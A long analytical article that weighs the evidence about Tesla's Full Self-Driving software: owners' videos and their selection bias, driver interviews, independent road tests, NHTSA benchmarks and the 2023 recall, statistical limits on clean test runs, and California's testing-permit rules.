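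Critics also choose which drives to post. In February 2022 Ogan posted a video of a 22-minute, 4.5-mile drive in Boston with what he called "WAY too many interventions". As Jalopnik's *Here's Yet Another Scary Tesla FSD Beta Video To Fret Over* notes, he included a map of the route, which makes the video much more useful than a short clip. But he also called the drive typical, and one drive can't show that. Kim Paquette, a tester in Newport, Rhode Island, had to intervene several times a minute in an 18-minute video on version 10, the same version Russell was praising in Seattle. Paquette and Russell could both have been honest, because they were driving on different roads.

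Vice noted in March 2021 that people edited some test videos to flatter the software and others to make it look worse. It chose AI Addict's drives because they fell in between. A video is more convincing when it goes against the poster's own views, as when a fan films a failure or a critic films a clean drive. Russell and Omar Qazi filmed a comparison with Waymo to show that Tesla's approach was good enough, but WhichCar thought the result showed the opposite.

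Watching all the available videos greatly reduces the bias introduced by short clips, though riders still decide what to post. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, Timothy Lee shared an unflattering clip, then decided that short clips could mislead. For Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, he watched more than 16 hours of driving on nearly 100 rides, all posted by pro-Tesla influencers. Lee estimated that the service had covered fewer than 10,000 driverless miles. Even if the cars had made no serious errors over that distance, their true rate could still be one every 3,300 miles.

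Tesla's own collection of clips has a similar bias. TechSpot reported that former employees who reviewed footage from customers' cars described frequent mistakes. Hundreds of people do this work in a Utah office. Their accounts are good evidence that the errors extended well beyond the cars of a few YouTubers. But Tesla deliberately collected video of failures and disengagements, so reviewers would see plenty of errors even if the cars rarely made them.

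Videos are also weak evidence of how well ordinary owners supervise. Vice thought the testers seemed to be fairly good safety drivers, alert and with their hands near the wheel. A commuter on a familiar road may have less reason to watch for the car's mistakes than someone making a video about them.

### What makes a clip good evidence

A clip can still prove that an error happened, which is enough to disprove a claim that it never does. How much more it proves depends on what the camera recorded. Press accounts of four of the best-known incidents give these details:

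| Incident | Footage | Version | Car's screen | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monorail, 2021 | Cut from a longer video, later deleted | 10 | Route went straight | Braked and took over |
| Cyclist, 2022 | Part of a longer video | 10.9 | No mention of the cyclist | Grabbed the wheel |
| Green post, 2022 | Nine-minute video | 10.10, with build number | No mention of the post | Grabbed the wheel too late |
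| Crosswalk, 2023 | A few seconds | 11.4.1 | Showed the pedestrian | No mention of the pedals |

Uncut footage shows how the car got into trouble, for example by choosing the wrong lane a block earlier. It should include sound, because a chime can help show whether the software gave a warning or the driver took over. One of the first beta videos, filmed with four cameras, had no sound. A camera on the driver's feet would also have helped in the crosswalk clip.

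The version number, ideally with the full build, lets other owners try the same place with the same software.

The car's screen normally shows whether the system is on. When a video doesn't show the screen, even researchers can misidentify the software. Song and Shangguan include a clip from Switzerland in which a Tesla "in FSD mode" does not stop for a person in a wheelchair. At the time, Tesla offered its city-street software to customers only in North America, so the car was probably running an older assistance system.

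It can be unclear even where a video was filmed. A reader of Understanding AI thought two of the clips from Tesla's robotaxi launch came from New York, not Austin.

The best evidence would be the car's logs, which can record steering, pedals and whether the system was on, many times a second. A crash video that a Twitter user saved in December 2021 shows why logs are needed. The car veered left toward an SUV, and the driver grabbed the wheel. According to Carscoops, switching the system off took so much force that the driver overcorrected, and the car left the road, jumped an embankment and stopped in front of a house. The software may have caused the swerve, and the driver most of the damage. A video of a moving steering wheel can't reliably show who is turning it, but logs could show when the driver took over from the software.

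Tesla has this data, and Vice observed that the company's supporters often appeal to it when a clip looks bad. Regulators can demand information from Tesla, but official records can be slow to arrive. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). An owner can post a video the same evening, and a 2026 petition still relied on such videos.

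## What owners reported and what outside testers found

Owners choose which drives to post as videos, but an interviewer can ask about the rest, including those where the owner lost patience and switched the software off. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla drivers when and why they switched it off.

### Interviews with 103 drivers

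The two researchers, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, found their respondents on Tesla forums and on Discord, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Instagram. They relied on respondents' own statements that they had the software. About 82% used both FSD Beta and ordinary Autopilot, and the rest had only Autopilot. Roughly 85 people could therefore describe FSD Beta from experience.

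In the Zoom interviews, respondents read the questions on their own screens and moved on when they were ready, which gave the interviewer little chance to steer them. The 2023 paper covers two of the questions: whether and why drivers disengaged each system, and when the systems disengaged themselves. Nordhoff sorted the answers using an existing list of disengagement causes and added categories for those that did not fit. Every category in the results came up at least five times.

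The paper doesn't say how many drivers reported each category of fault, so a listed fault may have bothered five drivers or eighty. It also doesn't mention a second person sorting the answers independently, a check that would have shown how much the categories depended on one reader's judgment.

Some respondents mentioned version 10.2 or complained that the car no longer rolled through stop signs, a setting Tesla disabled in early 2022. These respondents were probably describing mostly version 10, which appears in many of the best-known videos.

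Several drivers described erratic steering. One said the wheel twisted back and forth forcefully as the car approached a junction. Another had one hand on the wheel and an elbow on the armrest when the car swerved hard enough to bend the driver's wrist and pull the elbow off the armrest. That driver saved the dashcam video and checked it for a person or an animal, but found nothing that could explain the swerve.

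Others said the car had steered into adjacent traffic. In one case, on a straight road, it tried to swerve left into the vehicle beside it. In another, it drove into the oncoming lane.

Drivers also reported problems with parking, bike and bus lanes. One commuter's car tried to move into the same bus lane on every trip, and the driver had to cancel the move each time. This report is more informative than one bad drive because the commuter passed the same spot repeatedly and was not making a video. Another driver said the car sometimes chose the parking lane and sometimes the correct one, and that there was no way to predict which.

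After stopping at a stop sign, the car creeps forward until its cameras can see the cross traffic. This creeping was one of the main reasons drivers took over at intersections. They complained that the car crept or sat still when nobody was coming, and many simply tapped the accelerator.

At unprotected left turns, the same car could be both too cautious and too aggressive. One driver saw it pass up a good gap in traffic, wait until three cars were coming, and then suddenly try to turn. Making the software more assertive or more cautious would not fix this, because the error is in the timing.

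### What the interviews can support

Drivers also took over when the car had done nothing wrong. One driver braked for stopped traffic about 80% of the time, despite being "pretty sure" the car would have stopped. Another said they disengaged mostly out of courtesy, because a creeping car might worry other drivers. Some took over because they were embarrassed or because a passenger hated the system, including one man whose wife had told him to get the divorce papers if he used it again with her in the car.

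A count of disengagements depends partly on the driver's patience. One respondent had never gone more than about a kilometer without having to intervene. Another rarely intervened unless an impatient driver was behind the car. Much of that gap could come from different roads or from different ideas of when to step in.

People also chose when to use the software. Respondents switched it off when they were tired, in heavy traffic, on unfamiliar roads, or after an update that made it drive badly in their area. One used it only where they would feel comfortable training a new driver. The miles driven with the software on are therefore easier than average and supervised by less tired drivers, so any figure based on owners' ordinary driving, including Tesla's crash rates, makes the software look better than it is.

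The respondents were 91% male, with an average age of 42, and 30% were engineers. Nordhoff and De Winter acknowledge that these early adopters don't represent users of such cars in general. But an owner's sex doesn't affect whether the car steers into a bus lane, so the sample is good enough to establish that the software made these errors for many people in many places. It is much less useful for estimating how soon a typical driver would take over, or how many would give up on the software.

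The direction of the bias is also unclear. People who join Tesla forums tend to like the product, but some go looking for its faults. One respondent tested every update on the same stretches of road to see if it still failed there. The interviews aren't fully independent of the videos either, because the researchers recruited on YouTube and one respondent answered partly by playing YouTube clips.

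### Road tests of the beta, 2021 and 2022

Outside testers can choose the route and count every error, but the early tests of FSD Beta did little of either. Consumer Reports criticized version 9 in July 2021 without having driven it. According to its article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, it was still waiting for Tesla to send the update to its own Model Y, and its experts relied on videos that owners had chosen to post. In those videos, cars missed turns, scraped bushes and headed toward parked cars.

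In late 2022, Consumer Reports put twelve driver-assistance systems through 40 tests each, on a track and a 50-mile loop of public roads, and ranked Tesla's Autopilot seventh, according to Teslarati's *Ford BlueCruise, GM SuperCruise ranked as best Driver Assistance systems*. Because the ranking covered Autopilot and not FSD Beta, it doesn't show how FSD Beta handled city turns.

*We tried Tesla’s ‘full self-driving.’ Here’s what happened* describes a morning in Brooklyn in November 2021, when CNN's McFarland rode in the back seat of a Model 3 belonging to Jason Tallman, an owner who posts his drives on YouTube. They drove on Flatbush Avenue, a crowded road toward Manhattan. The car nearly crashed into a construction site, tried to turn into a stopped truck, and tried to drive down the wrong side of the road. It also braked so unexpectedly that a car behind nearly hit it. At one corner, though,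 it waited for a dozen small children to cross, then for a cyclist, and made a smooth turn.

McFarland doesn't give the software version, the distance or the number of interventions, so nobody can calculate an intervention rate or repeat the test. He chose a street that is hard for human drivers, and had watched more than a hundred owners' videos beforehand. His account still adds to those videos because he was in the car for the whole morning and had no channel or Tesla fan base to please. BGR's *Watch Tesla's Full Self-Driving Mode Almost Kill A CNN Reporter* describes a CNN video from the same avenue with Michael Ballaban, the site's transportation editor, at the wheel.

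CNBC rode with three owners in different parts of the country, according to InsideEVs' *Watch CNBC Try Tesla Full Self-Driving In Three Different Locations*. The first, in Brooklyn, was a self-confessed Tesla fan who owned the company's stock. Varying the location was a good idea, but the drivers and their habits also varied, so a difference between rides could come from any of the three.

The Dawn Project ran a much more controlled but also much more disputed test. In August 2022 it published footage of a Tesla on a closed track in California repeatedly hitting a child-sized dummy at the end of a lane of traffic cones. Tesla's supporters doubted that FSD Beta was on, and the Dawn Project responded with more footage and a sworn statement from its driver. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also had reasons to want the car to fail. He runs a company that sells software to carmakers, and he had campaigned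 for the US Senate that spring on the dangers of FSD.

The test's set-up matters more than the testers' motives. Two rows of cones resemble a construction zone, which Tesla had told the California DMV its software might not handle, and a motionless dummy lacks the movement that helps software recognize a child. Some owners replied with videos in which their cars stopped for dummies, or even for their own children. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the scenes were different. If a car hits the dummy in all three runs, we can be 95% confident that it fails more than 37% of the time in that exact set-up (0.37³ is about 0.05), but we can't infer the failure rate for children on real streets.

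### AMCI Testing's 1,000 miles

The first large outside test with a published intervention count came in September 2024, after the beta had become FSD (Supervised). AMCI Testing (2024) drove more than 1,000 miles on versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, on city streets, two-lane rural highways, mountain roads and freeways. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. InsideEVs reported that in one case the car ran a red light in the city at night.

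AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* explains that the company's drivers had to take over whenever the software put the occupants, other motorists or the public at risk. Only those takeovers counted, so a tap on the accelerator out of impatience did not. AMCI wants regulators to set one definition for all such systems, because without one a strict tester and a relaxed tester will report different numbers for the same car.

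With 75 interventions, the 95% range from chance alone is about 59 to 94, so the true rate on those roads was probably between one every 11 miles and one every 17. The range should be somewhat wider because errors cluster at difficult places rather than occurring independently. Even so, 1,000 miles is plenty to measure something this common.

AMCI then drove a car with Hardware 4 and version 12.5.4 about 300 miles in and around New York City. AMCI Testing's *Latest hardware and software are still suspect with excessive interventions* (2024) reports one intervention every 11 miles and presents this as worse than the first result. That is about 27 interventions over 300 miles, compared with 23 expected at the earlier rate. Chance could easily explain the difference, so it does not show that the system performed worse.

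Owners' logs look far better. Electrek compared AMCI's result with more than 14,000 miles of crowdsourced data on version 12.5.1, which showed 31 miles between disengagements and 174 miles between critical ones. AMCI's interventions resemble the critical disengagements but happened about 13 times as often.

Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the roads driven. For city driving alone, Fortune (2025) reported crowdsourced figures of 21 miles per critical intervention on version 12.5 and 40 on the next version. The figure for version 12.5 is quite close to AMCI's 13. The remaining difference could come from professional drivers taking over earlier, and from owners switching the software off before places where they expect trouble, as many of the people in the Delft interviews did. The increase to 40 miles is encouraging, though volunteers supplied the data and may have driven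 different streets with the new version.

### Version 14

In January 2026 MotorTrend named version 14 the best driver-assistance system on the market. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wins MotorTrend’s Best Driver Assistance Award* (2026) reports that the magazine thought no other system came close, although it had been one of the software's loudest critics. It had faulted older versions for erratic behavior and near misses, and had preferred rivals such as GM's Super Cruise. Briefly's *Tesla FSD Supervised wins MotorTrend's Best Driver Assistance Award* reports that the magazine's testers now found the car much smoother at unprotected left turns, in traffic circles and on dense city streets.

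That is strong evidence of improvement, since these are the places where owners had complained most and the magazine had been hard to please. But an award ranks products against each other. Super Cruise is mainly a highway system, so Tesla's system could win easily on city streets and still make errors that a driver must catch.

Other reviewers who knew version 12 also noticed the change. Electrek drove more than 125 miles on version 14.2.1.25 and found it more confident and more human, with smoother acceleration and braking. It also noted that the car could now drive from one parking space to another, which removed many disengagements without improving the driving, so comparisons of old and new disengagement counts have to allow for this. An owner in northern Wisconsin wrote in CleanTechnica (2026) that the car drove like a professional most of the time, and praised its accurate, wide turns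 at intersections. Nearly all of this owner's three months of driving was around a small town.

Researchers in Australia had much more trouble. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily drives in a Model Y on roads in Queensland. Zheng's team intervened on every trip in more than 100 days. It recorded over 500 "safety-critical events", which included interventions and other moments that revealed an important limitation. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, and the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time when speed limits were time-restricted, such as in school zones. Near a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the car might otherwise have stopped on the tracks.

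Zheng's article gives no software version or mileage, so five events a day could mean one every 5 miles or one every 50. The article does show that the errors were mostly in everyday situations and often recurred in the same places, which makes them easier to fix than errors that happen only in rare circumstances. Zheng also thought the car handled many drives with a precision that people would struggle to match.

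### European roads

European regulators must approve a system before drivers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested FSD (Supervised) for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads, then approved it in April 2026. EVWire reports over 1,000 test runs and a review of data from 1.8 million kilometers. RDW warns that American and European cars run different software, so results from one region don't apply directly to the other.

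Belgium drove another 5,000 kilometers to check how the system handled differences from Dutch roads, including trams and bicycle streets, according to EVWire. Flanders approved the system in June. In July, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested a car for three days over about 400 kilometers. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car often sped in zones with limits of 20 or 30 km/h. Its screen showed that it had recognized a 30 km/h sign, but then often displayed a limit of 50.

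*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) gives more exact figures from the group. The car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them. It did not show the correct limit on any of six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority and cars may not overtake them. The driver had to abort several attempts to pass cyclists.

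Landymore's headline is hard to reconcile with the group's own finding that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often yielded to them. The main problem was that the software didn't account for local rules. Six streets are enough to show this, because software that handled even 40% of cycle streets correctly would have less than a 5% chance of getting all six wrong.

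The Flemish transport ministry replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must step in when the system misapplies a rule. That is correct for a Level 2 system, but a driver who relied on the screen for the speed limit would have seen the wrong one.

In a filmed drive in the Netherlands that CleanTechnica (2026) discusses, the car had trouble with speed limits too. On narrow roads without a center line, it kept so far left that oncoming cars almost had to leave the pavement. The video comes from a channel named after Xpeng, a competing carmaker, so the route may not have been chosen neutrally.

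| Test | Version | Roads | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2021 (McFarland) | Not given | Flatbush Avenue, Brooklyn | Not given | "Plenty" of interventions |
| AMCI Testing, September 2024 | 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 | City, rural, mountain, freeway | Over 1,000 miles | Over 75 interventions |
| AMCI Testing, October 2024 | 12.5.4 | In and around New York City | About 300 miles | One intervention every 11 miles |
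| Queensland, 2026 (Zheng) | Not given | Everyday roads | Not given; over 100 days | Intervention on every trip |
| Johanna.be, 2026 (Claims Journal) | European release | Belgium, including streets around Brussels | About 250 miles | Frequent speeding; illegal attempts to pass cyclists |

### Why NHTSA's benchmark doesn't settle the matter

In 2026 the Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new tests for driver assistance. The name suggests an official verdict on FSD, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* lists what the car had to do. Four of the eight tests are new:

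- automatic emergency braking for pedestrians
- lane keeping assistance
- blind spot warning
- blind spot intervention

The older four cover forward collision warning, lane departure warning, and two kinds of braking help when a crash is close.

These features back up a human driver. None of the tests requires the car to follow a route, get into a turn lane, choose a gap in oncoming traffic, or decide who goes first at a crosswalk. A car could pass all eight and still turn the wrong way into a one-way street. A good result on the pedestrian test is welcome, but that test covers the last moment before a collision and doesn't measure how often the software steers the car into that situation.

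Europe's best-known safety ratings have a similar gap. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* describes grades for features such as speed limit detection, adaptive cruise control, driver monitoring and collision avoidance. Those grades would reflect the speed-limit errors in Belgium, but not a wrong lane at an intersection.

### How much a clean test proves

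The statistical rule of three applies to road tests as well as videos. If a car drives n miles without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n per mile. The rule assumes that errors occur independently at an average rate of r per mile, so the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

| Miles without a failure | Rules out more than one failure per |
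|---|---|
| 125 | 42 miles |
| 1,000 | 333 miles |
| 20,000 | 6,667 miles |
| 3 million | 1 million miles |

Driving 1,000 miles without a serious error is thus compatible with a rate of one every 333 miles, or about one every 11 days for someone who drives 30 miles a day. The rule also assumes that the test roads resemble the ones people will drive, so 1,000 miles on one easy loop is weak evidence of how the software will perform on Flatbush Avenue.

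*This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports a real example of the 20,000-mile row. The owner, who lives in Washington State and sells lidar equipment, takes his Model 3 on long trips. Nobody could have gone nearly that far without intervening in the beta. But he made the news because of his record, so it is a poor sample. If the software needed a correction every 5,000 miles on average, about 18 in every 1,000 owners who drove 20,000 miles would still not have had to make one. Long trips also usually involve a lot of highway driving, and an owner with a streak to protect may let small errors pass.

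Tesla can log far more test miles than outside testers can. Tesla's *Article 39* reports over 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software's performance. By the rule of three, the rate of such collisions is below about one per 264,000 miles, with 95% confidence. However, Tesla's engineers were supervising, so the figure describes the software and a trained driver together.

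Comparing two versions also takes a lot of driving. If the old version makes a critical error every 174 miles, as in the crowdsourced data, and the new one halves that rate, a 1,000-mile test of each would produce about six errors for the old version and three for the new. Chance could easily explain that difference. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 24 errors against 12, or about 4,200 miles on each version.

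In 2021, CJ Moore of Tesla mentioned to the California DMV a figure of one or two million miles per driver interaction for cars that drive themselves. Demonstrating even the lower figure would take three million miles without any driver interaction. One car averaging 25 mph day and night would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, and Tesla could not change the software during that time.

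## The February 2023 recall and who checks software before release

No US authority tested FSD Beta before Tesla sent it to customers. American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually steps in afterward, when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Tesla recalled FSD Beta three times, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Each time it sent the remedy as an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to visit a service center.

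### A bug and a design choice

In October 2021, version 10.3 introduced a communication error that could set off false collision warnings or make the car brake for no reason. That month, Tesla put the cars back on version 10.2, sent out a corrected 10.3.1 and recalled 11,728 cars. Its own testing had missed the fault. Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, quotes Musk's explanation that internal testing can't cover every combination of hardware and conditions, "hence public beta", which implies that customers do part of the testing.

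The February 2022 recall covered nearly 54,000 cars whose software Tesla had deliberately programmed to roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had told owners that the "Assertive" driving profile might do this. NHTSA warned Tesla that the agency could act against "intentional design choices that are unsafe", and Tesla switched the feature off.

More testing might have caught the braking fault in version 10.3. It would not have prevented the rolling stops, because Tesla's specification allowed them and the software would have passed any test based on it. For the rolling stops to be removed, someone outside the company had to object to the specification.

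### How Tesla and NHTSA described the 2023 defect

The third recall, number 23V-085, was much larger. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla for a recall because it had concerns about FSD Beta in four driving situations. The two sides met many times over the following days, and Tesla agreed to the recall on February 7. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the form on which Tesla described the defect, covers 362,758 cars, which was every US car that had FSD Beta or was about to receive it. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect.

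Tesla filed the form on February 15. The next day NHTSA replied with NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), a letter that describes the same four situations much more bluntly:

| Situation | Tesla's description | NHTSA's description |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights | Driving through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow | Entering on a steady yellow "without due caution" |
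| Stop signs | The "perceived duration" of the car's "static position" | Entering without a complete stop |
| Speed zones | Adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones | Responding too little to new limits, or to a driver's setting above the limit |
| Turn-only lanes | Changing lanes out of a turn-only lane to go straight | Going straight through the intersection from a turn-only lane |

A stale yellow light has been on for a while and will soon turn red. Tesla's wording on stop signs is so vague that it would also fit a car that waited too long. The two descriptions of the turn-only lane problem refer to different maneuvers. A late lane change is untidy, but a car that goes straight from a turn-only lane may cut across someone who reasonably expects it to turn.

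Tesla also mentioned the driver in its description of the defect, writing that the software could break "local traffic laws or customs" in these situations "before some drivers may intervene". NHTSA left the driver out and wrote that software that lets a car speed, or cross intersections unlawfully or unpredictably, raises the risk of a crash. The agency was treating Level 2 software as defective because of what it does by itself, even though a person is supposed to correct it. That is sensible, since otherwise no error could count as a defect as long as the manual told the driver to watch for it.

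In its form, Tesla called the circumstances "rare". Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, attributes the word to NHTSA, but it is not in the agency's letter. Neither the form nor the letter gives a rate. NHTSA told Krisher that it had found the problems in its own tests, so the recall doesn't depend on owners' videos.

### A recall without agreement

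Tesla wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily, out of caution. The recall was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because NHTSA had asked for it. If Tesla had refused, the agency could have made a formal finding and ordered a recall, and Tesla could have challenged the order in court. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, nobody had to rule on whether NHTSA was right.

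Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, the notice sent to owners, states that the company "has decided" that a safety defect exists. Federal rules prescribe that sentence, so it reveals little about what Tesla believed. More seriously, the notice mentions only "certain driving maneuvers in specific conditions" and names none of the four situations. An owner who read it carefully would still not have known to watch for stale yellow lights or turn-only lanes, at a time when the fix was not yet available and supervision was the only protection.

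Musk objected to calling an over-the-air update a "recall," which he said was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" He has a point about the word, which makes people think of a trip to the dealer, but a recall has legal consequences that an ordinary update lacks. NHTSA reminded Tesla that it had to notify owners, file eight quarterly progress reports, and fix any cars with the defect before selling them. The agency also told Tesla to amend its recall report, citing the requirement to describe its program for remedying the defect.

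For the 362,758 recalled cars, Tesla reported 18 warranty claims that might relate to the four situations, and no known injuries or deaths. The number of claims is nearly worthless as a measure of how often the software made these errors, because a warranty pays for repairs and a car that has just run a yellow light has nothing to repair. The earliest claim came in on May 8, 2019, about 17 months before Tesla released FSD Beta, so at least one of the 18 can't be about that software on a customer's car. The latest came in September 2022, before Tesla opened the program to every North American buyer.

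### What the four situations leave out

The four situations in the recall do not include steering toward people, posts, pillars or curbs, driving in a parking lane, following railroad tracks, or turning the wrong way into a one-way street. Only the situation involving turn-only lanes comes close to the lane errors in the best-known videos, and those videos rarely involve stop signs or yellow lights.

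The likely reason is that the four faults are easy to reproduce. A tester can approach the same stop sign fifty times and record whether the car stops, and the law on stop signs is clear. A swerve toward a cyclist may happen once in hundreds of miles and never again at the same place. A recall based on an agency's own tests will tend to cover common, repeatable violations and miss rare errors that may be more dangerous.

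NHTSA said that the recall did not address the full scope of its investigation, which stayed open, so the omission is not evidence that the software was safe. The recall also doesn't officially confirm the swerves in the videos.

### What the update changed

The fix came in version 11.3.1. According to *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*, Tesla began sending it out on March 6, 2023, 40 days after NHTSA's request. Cars with an older Nvidia Tegra processor got it later. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes the four changes.

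At yellow lights, the software now weighed how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would need to enter and clear the intersection, and how far across it would get before the light turned red. A stale yellow is difficult because the right choice can depend on how long the light has been yellow. At 35 mph, a car covers about 51 feet per second. It can stop from 200 feet away with gentle braking of about 0.2 g, but from 100 feet it has to brake hard, at about 0.41 g. A yellow light on such a road might last 3.5 seconds. If the light has just changed, the car at 100 feet can reach the line in about 2 seconds, well before red. If the light has already been yellow for 2 seconds, the same car would arrive just after it turns red, so its only lawful choice is to brake hard. When a car comes around a bend and the light is already yellow, the software can't determine how long it has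 been yellow.

Tesla changed how the car slows down as it approaches a stop sign, to make the maneuver "feel more perceptible and natural". NHTSA had complained that the car did not come to a complete stop. The new braking may well have fixed this, but Tesla didn't say so in the release notes.

The car began adjusting its speed earlier when it detected a speed limit sign. Tesla also removed the option to exceed the limit by a fixed number of miles per hour, leaving only a percentage. This is a real improvement in slow zones. A driver who had set the car to go 10 mph over would do 75 in a 65 zone, which is common, but also 35 in a 25 zone, which is 40% over the limit. With a 15% setting, the car would still do 75 on the highway but only 29 in the 25 zone. Tesla added a warning glow around the speed limit on the screen, but only when the set speed was more than 50% above the limit, which in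 a 25 zone means above 37.5 mph.

Tesla still let the car continue straight from a turn-only lane, but in certain cases the software would now treat this as a lane change and use the turn signal. The change would give other drivers some warning, but it did little to address lane selection, and the car could still end up in the wrong lane.

### Did the remedy work?

There is little public evidence on whether the recall update worked. *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, a page on a website that collects recall records, gives a completion rate of 96.5%, which would leave about 12,700 cars without the fix. That rate measures only installation, so it would be just as high if the update had no effect.

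Owners couldn't easily judge the fix by comparing their drives before and after. Version 11 also merged the highway and city software and changed many other things, so a drive might have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to the recall.

Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted from the start that an update could solve everything NHTSA had listed. He told Krisher that Tesla would have made the fixes long ago if it could. He argued that a car relying on cameras alone will miss things. That could explain a missed speed limit sign, but it explains the other faults less convincingly. A car that detects a stop sign but doesn't stop fully has a planning problem, and Tesla had already changed its cars' stop-sign behavior with an update in 2022.

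Rajkumar also asked whether NHTSA would require tests before Tesla sent out the fix. The agency answered only that it works closely with carmakers on remedies "to ensure adequacy". A useful test could have been small. If the old software failed to stop fully at one stop sign in ten, it would make 30 full stops in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so 30 in a row from the new version would be decent evidence of improvement. NHTSA had already run tests that found the faults, so it could have repeated them and published both sets of results.

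On July 3, 2023, NHTSA (2023) sent Tesla a request for data under its wider investigation of Autopilot. It did not mention the recall. The agency wanted:

- a list of every car, with its software, hardware and the date it entered the FSD Beta program
- the miles driven in each quarter, in total and with the system on, by model
- every change that might affect driver attention or how the software detects and responds to objects, including changes planned for the next 120 days

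Tesla had until July 19 to answer, with fines of up to $26,315 a day if it didn't. The mileage would have been especially valuable, since nobody can calculate an error rate from videos or complaints without it. The request for planned changes would let NHTSA learn about an update before customers received it, though that is far from approving the update.

In December 2023, Tesla issued a separate recall of Autopilot because it did too little to keep drivers attentive. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened a formal inquiry into whether that remedy worked. There seems to be no comparable public review of the FSD Beta fix. In 2025, NHTSA opened a new investigation into traffic violations by later versions of FSD, some of them involving the wrong lane. This makes it hard to believe that the 2023 FSD Beta update solved the problem.

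### Were owners testing a Level 4 car?

A recall comes after customers have already been driving with the software. California's rules might have applied earlier, because the state requires companies to get a permit before they test autonomous cars on public roads. Permit holders report their crashes and disengagements to the DMV. According to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), Tesla would have had to report all crashes on public roads, even those under manual control. The crash reports are public, which would have been a big improvement for outsiders who had little except YouTube to go on.

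Tesla answered that the rules did not apply because FSD Beta was Level 2. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes a December 2020 letter in which the company wrote that the final release would "continue to be" Level 2. Tesla said that truly autonomous features would come later and that it would get permits before releasing them to the public.

California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021) records Tesla's assurance on the March 9, 2021 call that its Autopilot team drove the cars every day before an update went out, and would know well in advance if the software was getting close to Level 3. Tesla therefore both tested the software and judged whether anyone else needed to test it. The DMV wrote back in April that it expected Tesla to seek permits before reaching Level 3, and warned that misunderstanding of the technology "can have tragic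 consequences", but it did not ask for a permit for the beta.

Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that Tesla had put its software at the wrong level. William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman works on the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. They published a shorter version as JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). The argument runs as follows:

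1. Under the SAE standard, a feature's level depends on what its maker designs the finished product to do. A Level 4 prototype doesn't become Level 2 because a test driver is watching it.
2. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That is a description of Level 4.
3. FSD Beta was therefore a Level 4 design under test, or Level 3 if the finished version would still need a driver when something failed.
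4. California allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test such cars, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car. Customers in their own cars did not qualify, so Tesla was deploying autonomous cars without the required permit.

Widen and Koopman also found that Tesla had worded its letters carefully. The company wrote about current capability, while the standard depends on intent. It promised not to "deploy" autonomous features without a permit, a promise that might not cover a test program. Its promise about the "final release" would mean little if the software stayed in beta forever.

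Some of this goes too far. They found no unambiguous statement from Tesla that the beta itself was Level 2, but the DMV's notes, which the agency had released that May, record Tesla as saying that it was "firmly in L2". The December letter is also clearer than they acknowledge, because a final release can only "continue" to be Level 2 if the pilot version already was.

The argument from design intent is much stronger, but it depends on whether the feature is City Streets or the Full Self-Driving package that customers paid for. Tesla had told the state that it did not intend City Streets to take over the whole driving task, while its website described the package as providing a car that needed no driver. Axios observed that Tesla had one message for customers and investors and another for legal authorities, and the software's automation level depends on which message one believes.

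Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had criticized Uber in 2016 for testing in California without following the same rules, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He agreed with Tesla that FSD Beta functioned as driver assistance, but he called it "aspirationally" an automated system because "Full Self-Driving" described the goal and "beta" meant it was still in development. California's law covers cars with the capability to drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and Smith read this as including cars that can't yet do so safely. Otherwise, the rules for testing with a driver would apply to nobody, since the driver is there because the car isn't safe without one.

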